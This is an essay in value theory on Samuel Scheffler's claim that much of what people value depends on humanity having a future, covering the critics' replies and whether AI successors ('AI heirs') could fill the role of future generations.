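# How much of what we value depends on a human future, and whether AI heirs could supply it

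## Scheffler's claim that our activities depend on people who will live after us

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, uses the phrase "collective afterlife" to mean the continued existence of other people after one's own death. He thinks that death is simply the end of a person, and he admits that his use of the word "afterlife" is a little teasing. Like most people, he takes for granted that human beings will still be around for a good while after he dies. In *The Afterlife*, a pair of lectures he gave at Berkeley, Scheffler (2012) argued that people rely on this assumption much more than they notice. If they lost it, he thought, a large part of what they now do would seem hardly worth doing.

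Scheffler's argument belongs to value theory, the part of philosophy about what is worth having, doing or caring about. When people discuss future generations, they mostly ask what the living owe them, such as a habitable climate. In *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, a short version of the argument for newspaper readers, Scheffler accepts those obligations and adds that the living also need their successors in order to flourish.

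### The asteroid and the last generation

Scheffler begins with a thought experiment that he calls crude and morbid. In the doomsday scenario, you will live out a normal lifespan, but you know that a giant asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. The asteroid doesn't shorten your life or harm your health, so if knowing about it changes how you live, the change must come from your thoughts about what happens after you die.

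Scheffler expects that few people would be indifferent to the collision, and that few would weigh the end of joy and friendship against the end of torture and genocide to decide whether it was bad on balance. He thinks most would feel "profound dismay", a phrase he intends as an understatement. He infers that people care about more than their own experiences and want the things they value to last.

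But part of the dismay is about the people you love. In the doomsday scenario, any of them still alive thirty days after your death die violently, many of them young, and that would horrify you even if the rest of humanity survived. Grief for children and friends might explain the whole reaction, so the scenario cannot show on its own that people care about humanity's future.

Scheffler removes that grief by turning to *The Children of Men*, a 1992 novel by P. D. James set in 2021, in a world with no recorded birth for more than twenty-five years. In this infertility scenario, nobody dies early, but no more children are born and humanity ends with the present generation. If we still dread this prospect, we must be dreading something other than our friends' early deaths. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, in a passage that appears in the John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox*, describes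 it as "the not-coming-to-be of mere strangers". Scheffler concedes that some particular attachments still matter in this scenario, because nations and traditions would die out sooner than they otherwise might, and their members would mourn them.

James imagines the infertile world as listless. Suicides rise, and the government opens pornography shops to keep up interest in sex in case fertility returns. Her narrator, an Oxford don, keeps trying to take pleasure in books, music and wine and mostly fails. Scheffler finds this picture plausible, though he grants that a novelist has no special authority on the matter. But selfishness also helps to break this society. As Hiller (2023) points out in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, people in the novel hoard goods because no younger generation will be there to look after them. In the film version, the factions go on fighting after a child is born.

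Scheffler anticipated a version of this worry. The youngest people in an infertile world would grow old with nobody to nurse them or keep an economy going, so they would have a purely selfish reason to call infertility a disaster. He answers by adding preprogrammed caregiver robots, which keep the last people comfortable until they die. He finds it incredible that people would then contemplate the end of humanity as calmly as they now contemplate their own deaths. He is also unconvinced that the horror comes only from disappointed expectations, and that people who had always known they were the last generation would accept it calmly. He thinks they would more likely lack confidence in their activities from the start.

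Both replies rest on Scheffler's sense of how people would react, and they offer little else to a reader who does not share it. Hiller thinks the question is empirical and that philosophers should work on it with social scientists. Scheffler would partly agree, since he says that such conjectures are of doubtful reliability and impossible to verify. He also uses "we" to mean only himself and whoever turns out to share his attitudes, and in the first instance only people who do not expect to survive their own deaths.

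### What the afterlife conjecture predicts

Scheffler's afterlife conjecture is that people in the infertility scenario would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, stop seeing reason to engage in many familiar pursuits, and become emotionally detached from them. He does not try to prove this. He says he finds it plausible, then assumes it is true and asks what follows.

The prediction covers three kinds of loss, each of which can be slight or complete. For example, a woman who restores old church organs might learn that hers is the last generation. She may then see less reason to go to the workshop. She may also become less emotionally invested in the work, so that a cracked pipe frustrates her less and a finished instrument no longer pleases her. Finally, she may doubt that restoring organs is worthwhile for anyone.

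Scheffler singles out these three losses because of his account of valuing. On that account, to value something is to believe it valuable, to be open to a range of emotions about it, to feel that those emotions are deserved, and to treat facts about it as reasons for acting. He still holds the main parts of this view. Thomas Nagel, reviewing Scheffler's 2025 book *One Life to Lead* in the London Review of Books, reports his claim that one can recognise the worth of any number of things but can value only some of them, because valuing takes investment. The three losses can therefore occur separately. The organ restorer might go on believing that her work is worthwhile but feel nothing when she does it, much as a depressed person might.

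Scheffler is most impressed by a comparison with ordinary mortality. Everyone knows that all the people now alive will be dead fairly soon, yet hardly anyone concludes that medicine or music is pointless. Cancer researchers work cheerfully even though the main benefits will probably come after they have died. Unsurprisingly, they would give up on a cure if they knew it was out of reach. Scheffler finds it more surprising that their own deaths discourage them so little, while the deaths of everyone else would discourage them so much.

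Scheffler concludes that in one narrow respect the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. His main point is that our confidence in what we do depends more on there being future people than on our living longer. He does not infer that we generally work harder for their good than for our own. Mark Johnston recounts in Boston Review that two of Scheffler's commentators still objected to his calling this a limit on egoism, since someone who dreads a collapse of meaning in his own life has a purely self-regarding reason to hope that humanity continues.

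### The activities at risk

Scheffler thinks that four kinds of activity are fairly clearly vulnerable:

- Projects with a goal, such as curing cancer, making bridges safe in earthquakes or reforming institutions. They are exposed if success lies far off, or if their value comes from helping many people over a long time. Cancer research is exposed on both counts.
- Work for an audience, including novels, music and much scholarship. Readers would not vanish at once in either scenario, but a writer who hopes for readers in the next century would have none.
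- Traditions, which Scheffler understands as practices for preserving what people value beyond any single lifespan. Someone who keeps one up is a custodian for successors, and here there are none.
- Projects on behalf of a community or a nation, where the aim is that the group should survive and flourish.

Scheffler also doubts that people in the doomsday scenario would be as keen to have children, since the children would die no later than thirty days after their parents.

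Scheffler is much more tentative about a further group of activities, which includes reading, music, enjoying nature, pursuing understanding, and the pleasures of food, drink and sex. He suggests that we regard these as parts of a good human life, and that our idea of a whole human life may assume a place in a chain of generations, even though none of the activities seems to depend on anything in the next century. If so, reading *The Catcher in the Rye* or eating an excellent dinner might not offer the same rewards to someone who knew the chain was about to end. He calls this idea suggestive, and expects that some people will find it implausible and that individuals' reactions would vary a good deal. When discussing the asteroid, he had said that projects aimed at personal comfort and pleasure seemed the least likely to suffer, though he wondered what would still be comforting then. His claim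 in the newspaper version is milder still, that people would turn to music, nature, family and food, and that these "might seem less fulfilling".

He also lists exceptions. Relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever. Friendship would still matter considerably and might matter more, although friendships usually draw on outside interests, which could weaken. Getting a hotel onto one's square in Monopoly would matter as much as before, because it never mattered outside the game.

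Scheffler says that he need not settle exactly which activities are at risk. That is fair for his purposes, because if many important activities depend on future people, then people are less self-sufficient than they suppose, even if other activities, such as eating dinner, do not depend on them. The range matters much more to anyone who asks what could replace a human future, since the answer depends on which activities need one.

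### The commentators, and the question of AI heirs

Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) contains these two lectures, a third on death and immortality, commentaries by four philosophers, and his reply to them. Harry Frankfurt holds that we value things like music and friendship partly for their own sake, so much of their importance would remain even if no one lived after us. Susan Wolf argues that the last generation would still have good reason to pursue much of what it cared about. Seana Shiffrin asks whether we want the particular things we value to last or want the practice of valuing to go on. Kolodny, who edited the book, writes mainly about the fear of death and whether an immortal life could be worth living.

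None of Scheffler's main cases includes anyone who takes over from humanity. The caregiver robots come closest, but he introduces them as nurses and is not concerned with what they do after the last patient dies. This report uses "AI heirs" to mean AI systems that would survive the last humans and carry on some human activities, such as proving theorems, playing string quartets and looking after libraries. The succession scenario adds AI heirs to the infertility scenario, in which humanity ends with the present generation, without violence and with no one dying early.

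The definition leaves open whether AI heirs would be conscious, whether they would count as people, and how far they would share human values. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the legal scholar and philosopher John Danaher describes more specific beings, which perceive the world and care about things much as humans do but are less prone to disease. He argues that making them could add meaning to lives now, and he widens the collective afterlife to include any "human-like beings" who live on after us. Scheffler defines the collective afterlife in terms of other people, so under his definition it would end with the last human unless the AI heirs were people too.

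Scheffler discusses nonhuman successors only in a footnote. He imagines that a new species of nonhuman persons suddenly appears on earth as humans die out, and says that its existence might provide "some consolation", depending on what the species was like and how its history was related to ours. He doubts that this would seem as good as human survival, partly because he doubts that we could feel at home in the new species' future as we can in our descendants' future. AI heirs would differ from his imagined species in one respect that he treats as relevant, since people would have built them and their history would be tied to ours from the start.

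If the critics are at least partly right and only some activities depend on the future, one might draw two conclusions. The first is that AI heirs would be sufficient, because they would only have to supply what those activities need, perhaps an audience for novels or someone to finish proofs. The second is that the future matters less than Scheffler thought, because activities that keep their full value for the last generation, as an evening of chamber music might, don't need AI heirs to preserve it. These conclusions are compatible, but both could be false. The activities that depend on the future, even if they are few, might be the ones people care about most, and they might need living human beings.

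## What it means for an activity to depend on the future

The afterlife dependence thesis is the general claim that the value of many present activities, or our valuing of them, depends on there being a collective afterlife. Two biologists who agree that cancer research depends on there being future people might hold different versions of this thesis. One might mean that her colleagues would stop coming to the laboratory if they learned that humanity was ending, and the other that the research would no longer be worth doing, whatever the colleagues did. Either could be right while the other was wrong. Scheffler's critics do not all reject the same version.

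### Predictions, judgments and false beliefs

The afterlife conjecture is a prediction about what people would believe, feel and do in the infertility scenario. Surveys and historical parallels could provide evidence for or against it, but they could not settle how people ought to react, because people sometimes despair without good reason or stay cheerful when they shouldn't. Predicting that the organ restorer would go to her workshop less often does not mean judging that she would be right to do so. The philosopher Travis Timmerman, in a reply to Scheffler, concentrates on how people should react.

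Scheffler separates these questions in his second lecture. He defends the attitudinal dependency thesis, that what matters to us depends on our confidence that others will live on. He distinguishes it from the evaluative thesis, that things are valuable only if others actually live on, and the justificatory thesis, that we have good reason to attach importance to things only if others live on. He thinks that the afterlife conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal thesis, and that it also suggests people tacitly accept the other two, but he grants that they might be wrong to.

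For most purposes we don't need to distinguish the belief that humanity has a future from the fact that it does, but the belief can be false. Suppose a novelist dies tonight, confident of readers in the next century, and next month an asteroid that nobody has noticed destroys the earth. Her work mattered to her until the end because she never lost that confidence. If its value depended on there actually being later readers, she was mistaken about its value.

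To test whether people care about having a human future or only about believing in one, Scheffler imagines that an all-powerful being offers the infertile world two options. It could restore humanity's future, along with a well-founded belief in it, or give people a drug that makes them falsely believe in such a future. Either would make their activities matter to them again. Scheffler expects that people would not think the options equally good, because they would expect the drug to leave them with a false belief. They want there to be future people, and only believing in them would not be enough. The same distinction applies to AI heirs. If the last novelist wanted readers who understood her, machines that only appeared to understand would comfort her in much the same way as the drug.

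Still, someone's reluctance to take the drug is evidence about what she thinks now, and she may be wrong. If music would keep its full value in an infertile world, the drug would lead people to a true belief about their music by giving them a false belief about the future.

Something can also cause us to stop valuing an activity without giving us a reason to. A mineral deficiency might make everyone lose interest in their work, but nobody would conclude that the work was worthless without the mineral. Scheffler thinks the end of humanity would be different, because we would see it as a reason why other things mattered less. He seems right about how it would feel. But depressed people often give reasons for their gloom too, and those reasons are not always good, so the feeling alone doesn't show that other things would matter less.

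Scheffler's confidence in the evaluative thesis varies with the activity. He finds it implausible that cancer research, work on earthquake safety, or efforts to secure a community's survival would be just as valuable if humanity were about to disappear. He is less sure about intellectual work. He imagines a historian who loses confidence in his planned research on Bulgarian military history. Scheffler is tempted to say that the historian has discovered how far the value of his work depended on its place in a continuing human history, though one could also say that the historian has made a mistake. The prediction that he would lose confidence fits both descriptions equally well, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

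### How much would be lost, and why

An activity could lose some or all of its value. A cancer treatment discovered in the first year of the infertility scenario would still help living patients for decades, so the research would lose many but not all of its beneficiaries. A forester who plants oaks for timber that will be ready in 150 years would lose that aim entirely, although he might still enjoy walking in the wood.

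Some activities might even become more important if humanity had no future. Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, points out that protecting the African rhino from humans would be pointless in the doomsday scenario, since the rhinos would die with the planet. In the infertility scenario it might become more urgent, because the rhinos would need protection only until humans died out. This project depends on the planet having a future, but not on humans having one.

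The rhino example also illustrates local dependence, in which a particular activity needs something specific from the future, such as enough time to finish, patients to treat, or apprentices to take over the workshop. Anyone who claims that an activity is locally dependent should be able to name what it needs.

Scheffler also claims, more broadly, that humanity as a continuing historical project is "the implicit frame of reference" for most of our judgments about what matters. Without it, he says, our sense of importance would begin to erode, even for quite solitary pursuits. He even says that the very idea of things mattering can keep a secure place in our thinking only if humanity has a future. This is background dependence, meaning that activities in general need a human future as their setting, whatever their particular aims.

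People playing Monopoly, for example, need nothing from the next century. But Scheffler suspects that people enjoy games partly as a relief from things that really matter, which are difficult and often go badly. If few things seemed to matter any more, there would be less to get relief from, and Monopoly might lose its appeal. He also considers the possibility that people would go on enjoying games, because pretended importance had turned out to be an acceptable substitute for the real kind. He doesn't claim to know which would happen.

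Claims of local dependence are much easier to argue about than claims of background dependence. A critic can answer a local claim by showing that the activity doesn't need the specific thing said to be missing, or that the last generation could get it elsewhere. Neither reply works against a claim of background dependence, because its defender already grants that nothing specific is missing. For the same reason, the defender has little evidence for the claim beyond the reactions he predicts.

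Scheffler also has to explain how long the future must be. He recalls nine-year-old Alvy Singer in *Annie Hall*, who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Most people know that humanity will end eventually and do their homework anyway. Scheffler concludes that we need humanity to last for a good, indefinitely long time after our deaths, but not forever. He isn't sure that we have a reason for this, and suggests that we don't know how to think about billions of years. That may explain why we are calm about humanity's eventual end, but it does not explain why the value of an activity would depend on whether humanity has a hundred years left or a million. Local dependence raises no such puzzle, because the time needed for an activity, such as a trial of a new drug, determines how much future it requires.

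### Valuing something for its own sake

The phrase "good in itself" can mean two things, which makes it an unreliable test of whether an activity depends on the future. The test would separate long-term projects such as curing cancer, which need later people, from intrinsically valuable activities such as listening to Schubert, which don't. Frankfurt's objection to Scheffler relies on the notion of valuing something "for its own sake", which is easy to read as drawing the same division.

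Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, separates the distinction between ends and means from the distinction between sources of value. A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake and not only as a means to something else. It has intrinsic value in the strict sense if its value rests only on its own internal features, and extrinsic value if its value rests on its relations to other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives being round as an example of an internal feature and being loved as an example of a relational one. Many philosophers also use "intrinsic value" to mean final value, which makes the two easy to confuse.

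One of Korsgaard's examples is a mink coat. People who want one would not swap it for a warmer plastic parka, and they might list it among their hopes alongside travel and peace of mind, so they do not want it merely as a means of keeping warm. Yet nobody would care about coats if human beings did not feel the cold, and the mink coat's value also depends on economic and symbolic facts external to it.

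Kagan's example in *Rethinking intrinsic value* is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen's use is long over, but Kagan suggests that we could still reasonably value it for its own sake, and that the world would be poorer if someone destroyed it. The pen has this value because of what Lincoln did with it, so an identical pen that had stayed in a drawer would not have it.

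Kagan's example concerns a relation to the past, but relations to the future could work in the same way. A couple may treasure the evening they met partly because of the marriage that followed, without regarding the evening as a mere means to the marriage. Four friends who play string quartets for the sake of playing might value it partly because they are continuing a tradition that others will carry on. If the tradition were about to die out, their playing could lose some of its value, even though they never played in order to preserve it. So an activity that people value for its own sake may still depend on the future.

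The inference does hold for intrinsic value in the strict sense. G. E. Moore, the English philosopher who made the notion central to modern ethics, tested for it by imagining a thing existing in "absolute isolation" and asking whether it would still be good. The infertility scenario is a much milder test, since it removes only the people who would have come later. If an evening of Schubert would be good in absolute isolation, it would also be good in the last generation's concert hall. However, the listeners' enjoyment is one of the evening's internal features. If they were too dejected to enjoy it, the evening would be worth less, so Scheffler's prediction would still matter.

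Tucker disputes these examples in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, arguing that none of the three objects can have final value, which is supposed to be value that does not derive from the value of anything else. If the pen is valuable because it was useful, and it was useful because it helped to bring about something good, then its value does derive from the value of something else. The dress is Princess Diana's, which Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, consider valuable simply because she owned it. Tucker replies that its value must also depend on the value of her life, since the dress would have a different value if she had been a villain. He thinks that such things have sentimental value instead. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, makes a similar point about a man who values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage,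 and so values it neither for its own sake nor as a means.

If Tucker is right, the quartet players who value their place in a tradition do not, strictly speaking, value that part of their playing for its own sake. They have been describing it wrongly, but its value still depends on a relation to other people and would still be at risk if those people never came. The dispute therefore matters a lot to the theory of value but little to Scheffler's argument, which depends on whether the players' reasons for valuing their evenings involve later people.

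Valuing something for its own sake does not make it valuable either. In Langton's examples, a miser values money for its own sake although it is good only for what it buys, and penicillin was useful even before its discovery, when nobody valued it. Whether a violinist in the infertile world keeps loving her instrument or loses interest does not show whether playing it is still worthwhile.

### Activities with and without an end point

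Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, uses a different contrast to explain why successful people in middle age can find their lives hollow. In *How Schopenhauer's Thought Can Illuminate a Midlife Crisis*, he calls activities "telic" if they aim at a final state in which they are complete, such as walking home, teaching a class or getting married. "Atelic" activities, such as going for a walk, listening to music or spending time with friends, have no such state. Setiya worries that when we care mainly about telic activities, we remove each one from our lives by finishing it. *The Midlife Crisis* (2014) recommends valuing atelic ends as a remedy, because we cannot use them up.

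Setiya's contrast between telic and atelic activities looks useful here, although he is not writing about extinction. If atelic activities are complete at every moment, as he thinks, the last generation could apparently enjoy them in full, and only telic activities would need a future.

The distinction between telic and atelic activities does not match the distinction between activities that depend on later people and those that don't. Walking home is telic, but the last generation could still do it, just as they could bake bread, finish crosswords and complete many other projects within their own lives. Keeping up a religious tradition is atelic, since nobody ever finishes it, yet Scheffler thinks traditions are among the activities that most clearly need successors. An end point makes an activity dependent on later people only if the living cannot reach it themselves, or if reaching it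 would be worth little without later people.

The same activity can usually be described either as work toward a result or as something done for its own sake. In MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, Setiya says that he will not stop writing philosophy articles, but that the point is to do philosophy, not just to finish the article. This suggests that the cancer researcher could give up hope of a cure and go on doing biology for its own sake.

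Philosophers dispute whether she could do this. In *Midlife*, a review of Setiya's book of that name, Ridge (2022) quotes an objection from the philosopher Antti Kauppinen. Kauppinen argues that to philosophise for its own sake you must take your problem seriously, which you can't do if you think it makes no difference whether you solve it. If he is right, a researcher who stopped caring about the cure would lose the pleasure of the research too. Ridge disagrees and offers a counterexample in Twister, the party game in which people contort themselves on a plastic mat. The game works only if everyone tries to stay up, but the best moment comes when they all fall over, and nobody thinks staying up is important. So people can adopt a goal for the sake of pursuing it. Ridge adds that someone working on cancer or a novel can value the result and also pursue it partly for the sake of the work.

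Twister shows that people can hold such an attitude for the length of a party, but it is harder to imagine someone maintaining it through thirty years of failed experiments. The Twister players also have at least a chance of staying up, whereas a researcher may know that her project needs more years than humanity has left. In that case, it is not clear that she could even try to finish it.

### A cure, a novel, a quartet and a child

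Medical research is the easiest of these cases. It is telic, it is valuable mostly as a means, and it depends on the future locally, because it needs time and patients. How much value it would lose depends on how near the cure is and how many living people have the disease, whatever anyone believes. Researchers who wrongly believed that patients would go on being born would work more happily but help no more people. Calling the research a long-term project leaves out the enjoyment many scientists get from the puzzle, which might survive the loss of the patients if Ridge is right about goals.

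Writing a novel is harder to classify. A novelist in the infertile world could easily finish her book in her own lifetime, and many writers love the work itself. She would have living readers but no posterity. Altshuler argues that this lack matters even to people who write for the love of it, because their satisfaction comes from producing a work *for an audience*, and an achievement is in a sense incomplete until others appreciate it. He suspects that the appreciation has to continue for some time, since otherwise nobody could tell good work from a fad. He also distinguishes between valuing novels and valuing the writing of another one. The novelist might still think as highly of *Middlemarch* as before but see no point in finishing her own book.

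Novelists can hope for readers a century from now, even though most won't have any. Altshuler allows that a writer's audience may be imaginary, though he thinks it motivates her less once she knows that it can never be real. If he is right, writing can be worth doing for its own sake and still depend on the possibility of later readers. That would make it both a project and an intrinsically valuable activity, though the two are supposed to contrast.

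Four amateurs who play Haydn together on Thursday evenings don't seem to need anything from the future. They don't play in order to reach the end of the piece, and everyone they need is in the room. If their evenings would be worth less in the infertile world, it must be because of a relation such as their place in a tradition, or because human activities in general need a future as their background. This is also the case where predictions about what people would do are most likely to diverge from judgments about what they would have reason to do, since the players might be too miserable to play and still have excellent reasons to. A professional quartet that trains younger players, by contrast, needs students, and within a generation there would be none.

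Raising a child fits the contrast between telic and atelic activities worst of all. Setiya counts parenting as atelic and says that it is "complete at every instant". Ridge replies that it consists largely of telic tasks, such as getting a child to brush his teeth or do his homework, and that parents work hard for eighteen years to prepare their children to leave. Most parents value their children, and the time they spend with them, for their own sake. But much of what they do for a child day to day makes sense only if the child will grow up. Parenting therefore depends first on a specific future, the child's own adult life. The doomsday scenario might deprive the child of that life. In the infertility scenario the youngest children would still grow up and live out their lives, though their parents would be preparing them for a world that was emptying. Future strangers matter to parents partly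 because their child will have to live among other people.

The contrast between projects and intrinsically valuable activities therefore combines three questions that have separate answers: whether the activity has an end point, whether people value it for its own sake, and whether it needs anything from those who come later. Only the last bears directly on the afterlife dependence thesis. Anyone who defends or attacks the thesis has to say which of the following claims is in dispute:

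- **The prediction.** People who came to believe that humanity was ending would lose confidence and interest in many of their activities. This is the afterlife conjecture, and evidence about how people behave bears on it.
- **The local claim about value.** A particular activity would in fact be worth less, and people would have less reason to engage in it, because it would lack something that future people would have supplied. Whoever makes this claim has to name the missing thing and say how much of the value would go with it. AI heirs could make up the loss if they could supply the same thing.
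- **The background claim about value.** Activities in general would in fact be worth less, or nothing at all, if human history stopped, even where nothing specific was missing. AI heirs could prevent this loss only if their lives counted as a continuation of human history, or if a history of another kind would do as well.

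## Activities valued for their own sake: Frankfurt's objection

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that Scheffler had underestimated how much would still matter to people without a human future. Scheffler had allowed that relief from pain would matter, and that comfort and pleasure might. Frankfurt adds music, friendship and creative work. He holds that we value these things partly for their own sake, according to *How the Afterlife Matters*, a set of study questions from Oxford University Press on his essay of that name.

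### The argument and the artist

Frankfurt's claim covers anything we value for its own sake. The value of such a thing to us, in a phrase that Altshuler quotes, "does not depend entirely on the importance to us of something other than itself". Frankfurt does not number his premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. We value music, friendship and creative work at least partly for their own sake.
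2. If we value something for its own sake, its importance to us does not depend entirely on the importance to us of something else.
3. A human future is something else.
4. So music, friendship and creative work would keep at least some of their importance to us if we knew that humanity had no future.

Frankfurt supports this with an example from the doomsday scenario. He says an artist who produces a marvellous painting, string quartet or novel may find it enormously satisfying, even though nobody will be left to admire it after the asteroid strikes. This artist still has living admirers for the rest of her life and for thirty days after her death, and lacks only the admiration of later generations.

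Frankfurt thinks that even a scientist could work happily on a cure that would come too late to help anyone. He suggests that losing the future might do people some good, because they would focus on what is worthwhile in an activity itself and worry less about its results. Setiya gives similar advice to middle-aged people. Music and friendship are much better examples for Frankfurt than medical research, which is open to Kauppinen's objection about problems that people no longer care to solve.

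### What the word "entirely" leaves open

The word "entirely" makes the second premise easy to accept, since hardly anyone thinks that music matters to us only because people will be listening to it in 2150. But it also weakens the conclusion. Suppose one cellist values her playing mostly for its own sake and a little as a service to a tradition, while another values hers for the same reasons in the reverse proportions. Frankfurt's premises are true of both, yet in the infertility scenario the first would lose little and the second nearly everything.

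Even the modest conclusion that *some* importance would remain does not strictly follow. An activity's importance could depend only partly on the future and still disappear without it, just as a fire needs fuel as well as oxygen but goes out when the oxygen is gone. Frankfurt's argument works if the sources of importance add up, so that the rest remains when we subtract what the future contributes. It fails if they multiply, because the product is zero whenever one factor is zero.

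Background dependence is a claim of this multiplying kind. Scheffler suspects that good dinners matter to us as they do only because we assume that human life will go on. Someone who holds that view can accept that we value the dinner for its own sake, but deny that it would keep its value if we stopped assuming this.

Frankfurt's second premise is true with the word "entirely" in it, but it supports little. He could get a stronger conclusion by dropping the word, but he would then have to claim that the importance of a thing we value for its own sake does not depend on anything else at all. That is probably false. If Kagan is right about Lincoln's pen, we can value the pen for its own sake because of what Lincoln did with it.

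Still, the argument shows that when we value something for its own sake, we can't conclude that it is pointless now just because nobody will benefit from it later.

The premises are also about importance *to us*, and Frankfurt and Scheffler disagree about what that involves. For Scheffler, valuing something includes believing that it is valuable, so a violinist who lost that belief would no longer fully value her playing. Frankfurt denies that valuing requires this belief, so on his view she could come to think that playing had no worth and still care about it. This makes it easier to see how she could stay devoted to playing after the news about humanity, whether or not it was still worthwhile.

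Frankfurt also expects people to respond to the end of humanity in different ways, so he claims only that the artist *may* be satisfied. One contented painter would make that true. Scheffler makes a claim about what would happen to many people and many activities, and he can allow for a few contented painters.

### Making another quartet

Altshuler replies on Scheffler's behalf, mostly about people who make things. He thinks Frankfurt overlooks the distinction between valuing novels, for example, and valuing the writing of another one.

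The distinction is real, but it depends little on the future. There are already more good string quartets than living listeners will ever hear, and composers still write new ones. If the existing supply were a reason for composers to stop, it would already be one today. The distinction also barely applies to activities that leave nothing behind, such as a walk with a friend, because past walks don't form a stock that the two friends could admire instead of taking another.

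Altshuler also points out that good art usually takes hard work, and he suspects that few artists have such a burning need to express themselves that they would do that work whatever happened. Some would badly want to paint and still be unable to make themselves begin. He calls this a strange kind of paralysis, though not an uncommon one. He may well be right that this paralysis would become more common, but that would support only Scheffler's prediction about behaviour.

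He even expects that work people do for its own sake would suffer more than work they do for gain, which is nearly the opposite of what Frankfurt expects. A scholar who writes fashionable articles to win promotion could still win it if the universities kept running, and she would still want a comfortable life. His prediction seems plausible for a few years, at least for people with rent to pay, but it is hard to believe that people would stay ambitious for decades while losing their love of music.

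### An island with no readers

A better reply is Altshuler's point that people write and compose for an audience. He cites Aristotle, who thought that people who seek honour want it from competent judges and for the right reasons. They do still want the honour, and Altshuler thinks that receiving it is part of what makes someone worthy of it. That last claim goes too far, because most of Emily Dickinson's poems had few or no readers until after her death in 1886, and it is hard to believe that gaining readers made them better.

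A weaker claim about motivation is easier to defend. Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, observes that someone working out the perfect drum solo tends to have listeners in mind, even if he never means to play it for anyone. Altshuler says such work might become "somewhat less motivating" without any possible future audience. Frankfurt could accept this without changing his position, since he never claimed that the artist would lose nothing.

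Altshuler tests how far the pleasure of making something can motivate a person by imagining Frankfurt stranded on an island with a quill and a scroll. The island will sink shortly after his death, before anyone can discover it. Altshuler asks whether Frankfurt would pass the time writing a response to Scheffler, and thinks that most of us in his place would not, though we might not like to admit it.

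He is probably right about the scroll, but the island takes away both the future and everyone now alive, including Scheffler, to whom the response is addressed. A reply to an opponent is also an unusually social kind of writing. If the castaway had a violin instead of a quill, it would be much less surprising if he played it.

A fairer test would put a few hundred people on the island, all of them past having children, who meet every week. Frankfurt could read them his paper and hear their objections. It is far less obvious whether he would still bother to write it than it was on the empty island, and anyone who thinks he might has conceded that the empty island mainly tested the effect of loneliness.

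Frankfurt could give this answer, as Altshuler recognises. In his commentary, Frankfurt asks what would happen to our values if we had no contemporaries, and he concludes that much of what we care about would lose its importance. He thinks what matters to us is that there are other people, living now or later, who are in some way aware of us. If so, people alive now could be enough. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, finds many commentators taking a similar view of meaning in life, that it is enough to do good for ourselves or for loved ones who already exist.

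One of Altshuler's two reasons why the audience should extend into the future is his worry about fads. But lasting approval is only evidence that a novel is good, and a novel can be good without it. The infertile world would also have time to judge, since a book published in the year of the last births could still find readers seventy or eighty years later.

The other reason, which Altshuler takes from Scheffler, is that creative work gets part of its value from contributing to a continuing conversation. Altshuler finds a similar idea in the French existentialist Simone de Beauvoir, who held that whatever we achieve is only a "point of departure" for other people, and that we take up projects expecting someone to carry them further. This fits scholarship well. A historian wants colleagues to use her findings, and they will want others to use theirs, but the last few historians would have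 nobody to take up their work. The reason applies less well to a string quartet, because listeners can enjoy the performance fully without building on it. Altshuler's third reason involves the artist's own survival in her work, but it concerns why people want a future audience and does not show that a living one would be inadequate.

The main weakness in Frankfurt's answer is that a living audience would shrink in the infertility scenario. In the doomsday scenario, concert halls could stay full until the asteroid hits. But in the infertility scenario, by the time the youngest people are seventy, an orchestra might struggle to find eighty players, and a novelist might have few readers left. Contemporaries could replace posterity as an audience for a long while, but less and less well, and hardly at all for the last few people. Those people would lack an audience as well as a future, so their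 loss would not show that activities need a future as their background.

### Whether a good dinner needs a next generation

Replies about audiences do not apply to a person eating dinner or reading a novel alone. Scheffler has a different argument that would cover these cases. Although he gave it in his first lecture, before Frankfurt commented, it challenges Frankfurt more deeply than Altshuler's points about artists do.

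Scheffler suggests that our idea of a good life relies on a chain of generations, so we cannot assume a novel or an excellent meal would have the same significance for people who knew they were the last. He adds that we could not be sure what a good life would consist of in such a world, or even that we would call any life there good. He later extends this idea to friendship, which we also expect to have a certain place in a life.

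In the lecture he qualifies all this with "perhaps" and "if". He was more direct in remarks that appeared in The Dish's *How We Depend On Our Descendents* (2013), where he said he thinks we implicitly take for granted that our activities belong to a continuing chain of lives and generations. That is probably true of most people, but we can take something for granted without our enjoyment of dinner depending on it.

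Scheffler's third lecture gives the argument some indirect support. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues there that love, work, creativity and humour count as values for us because of their role in finite lives. If he is right, even goods that seem complete in themselves depend on the kind of life they belong to, and it would be less surprising if they also depended on later generations. But mortality limits what a person can do and forces her to choose. The absence of people after her death does not limit her dinners in this way, so Scheffler would need to explain how it affects them.

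His conclusion is also weaker than it may first appear. If we cannot assume that a meal would have the same significance, it does not follow that it would have less. It might have more for old friends sharing one of the last bottles from a vineyard that nobody will tend again. A good also does not need a complete life around it to be good. A woman who learns at thirty that she has a year to live will not have the life she pictured, and a concert that year may mean something different to her, but few people would say it was worth less.

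The idea of a good life need not assume a long human future, either. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that much biblical teaching tells people to show compassion and help those in distress while assuming that the end may be near, or that nobody can know when it will come. Scheffler could reply that he is writing about people without religious hopes, who may have nothing to put in place of a human future. But if religious hopes can take that place, the chain of generations is only one way to give a life context, and secular people might find another.

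The chain also raises a problem about the last generation. A discussion of Scheffler published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes the worry that life now would be meaningful only if an infinite stream of later generations kept "paying in". If a dinner's full significance requires only that later people exist, then only the last generation loses out. But if it requires that later people's lives are themselves fully significant, the last generation's loss passes to its parents and eventually to us, because humanity will end some day. Scheffler thinks we need a long future, not an endless one, so he needs the first version, on which the mere existence of successors is enough. However, he does not explain why their existence should improve a meal that they have nothing to do with.

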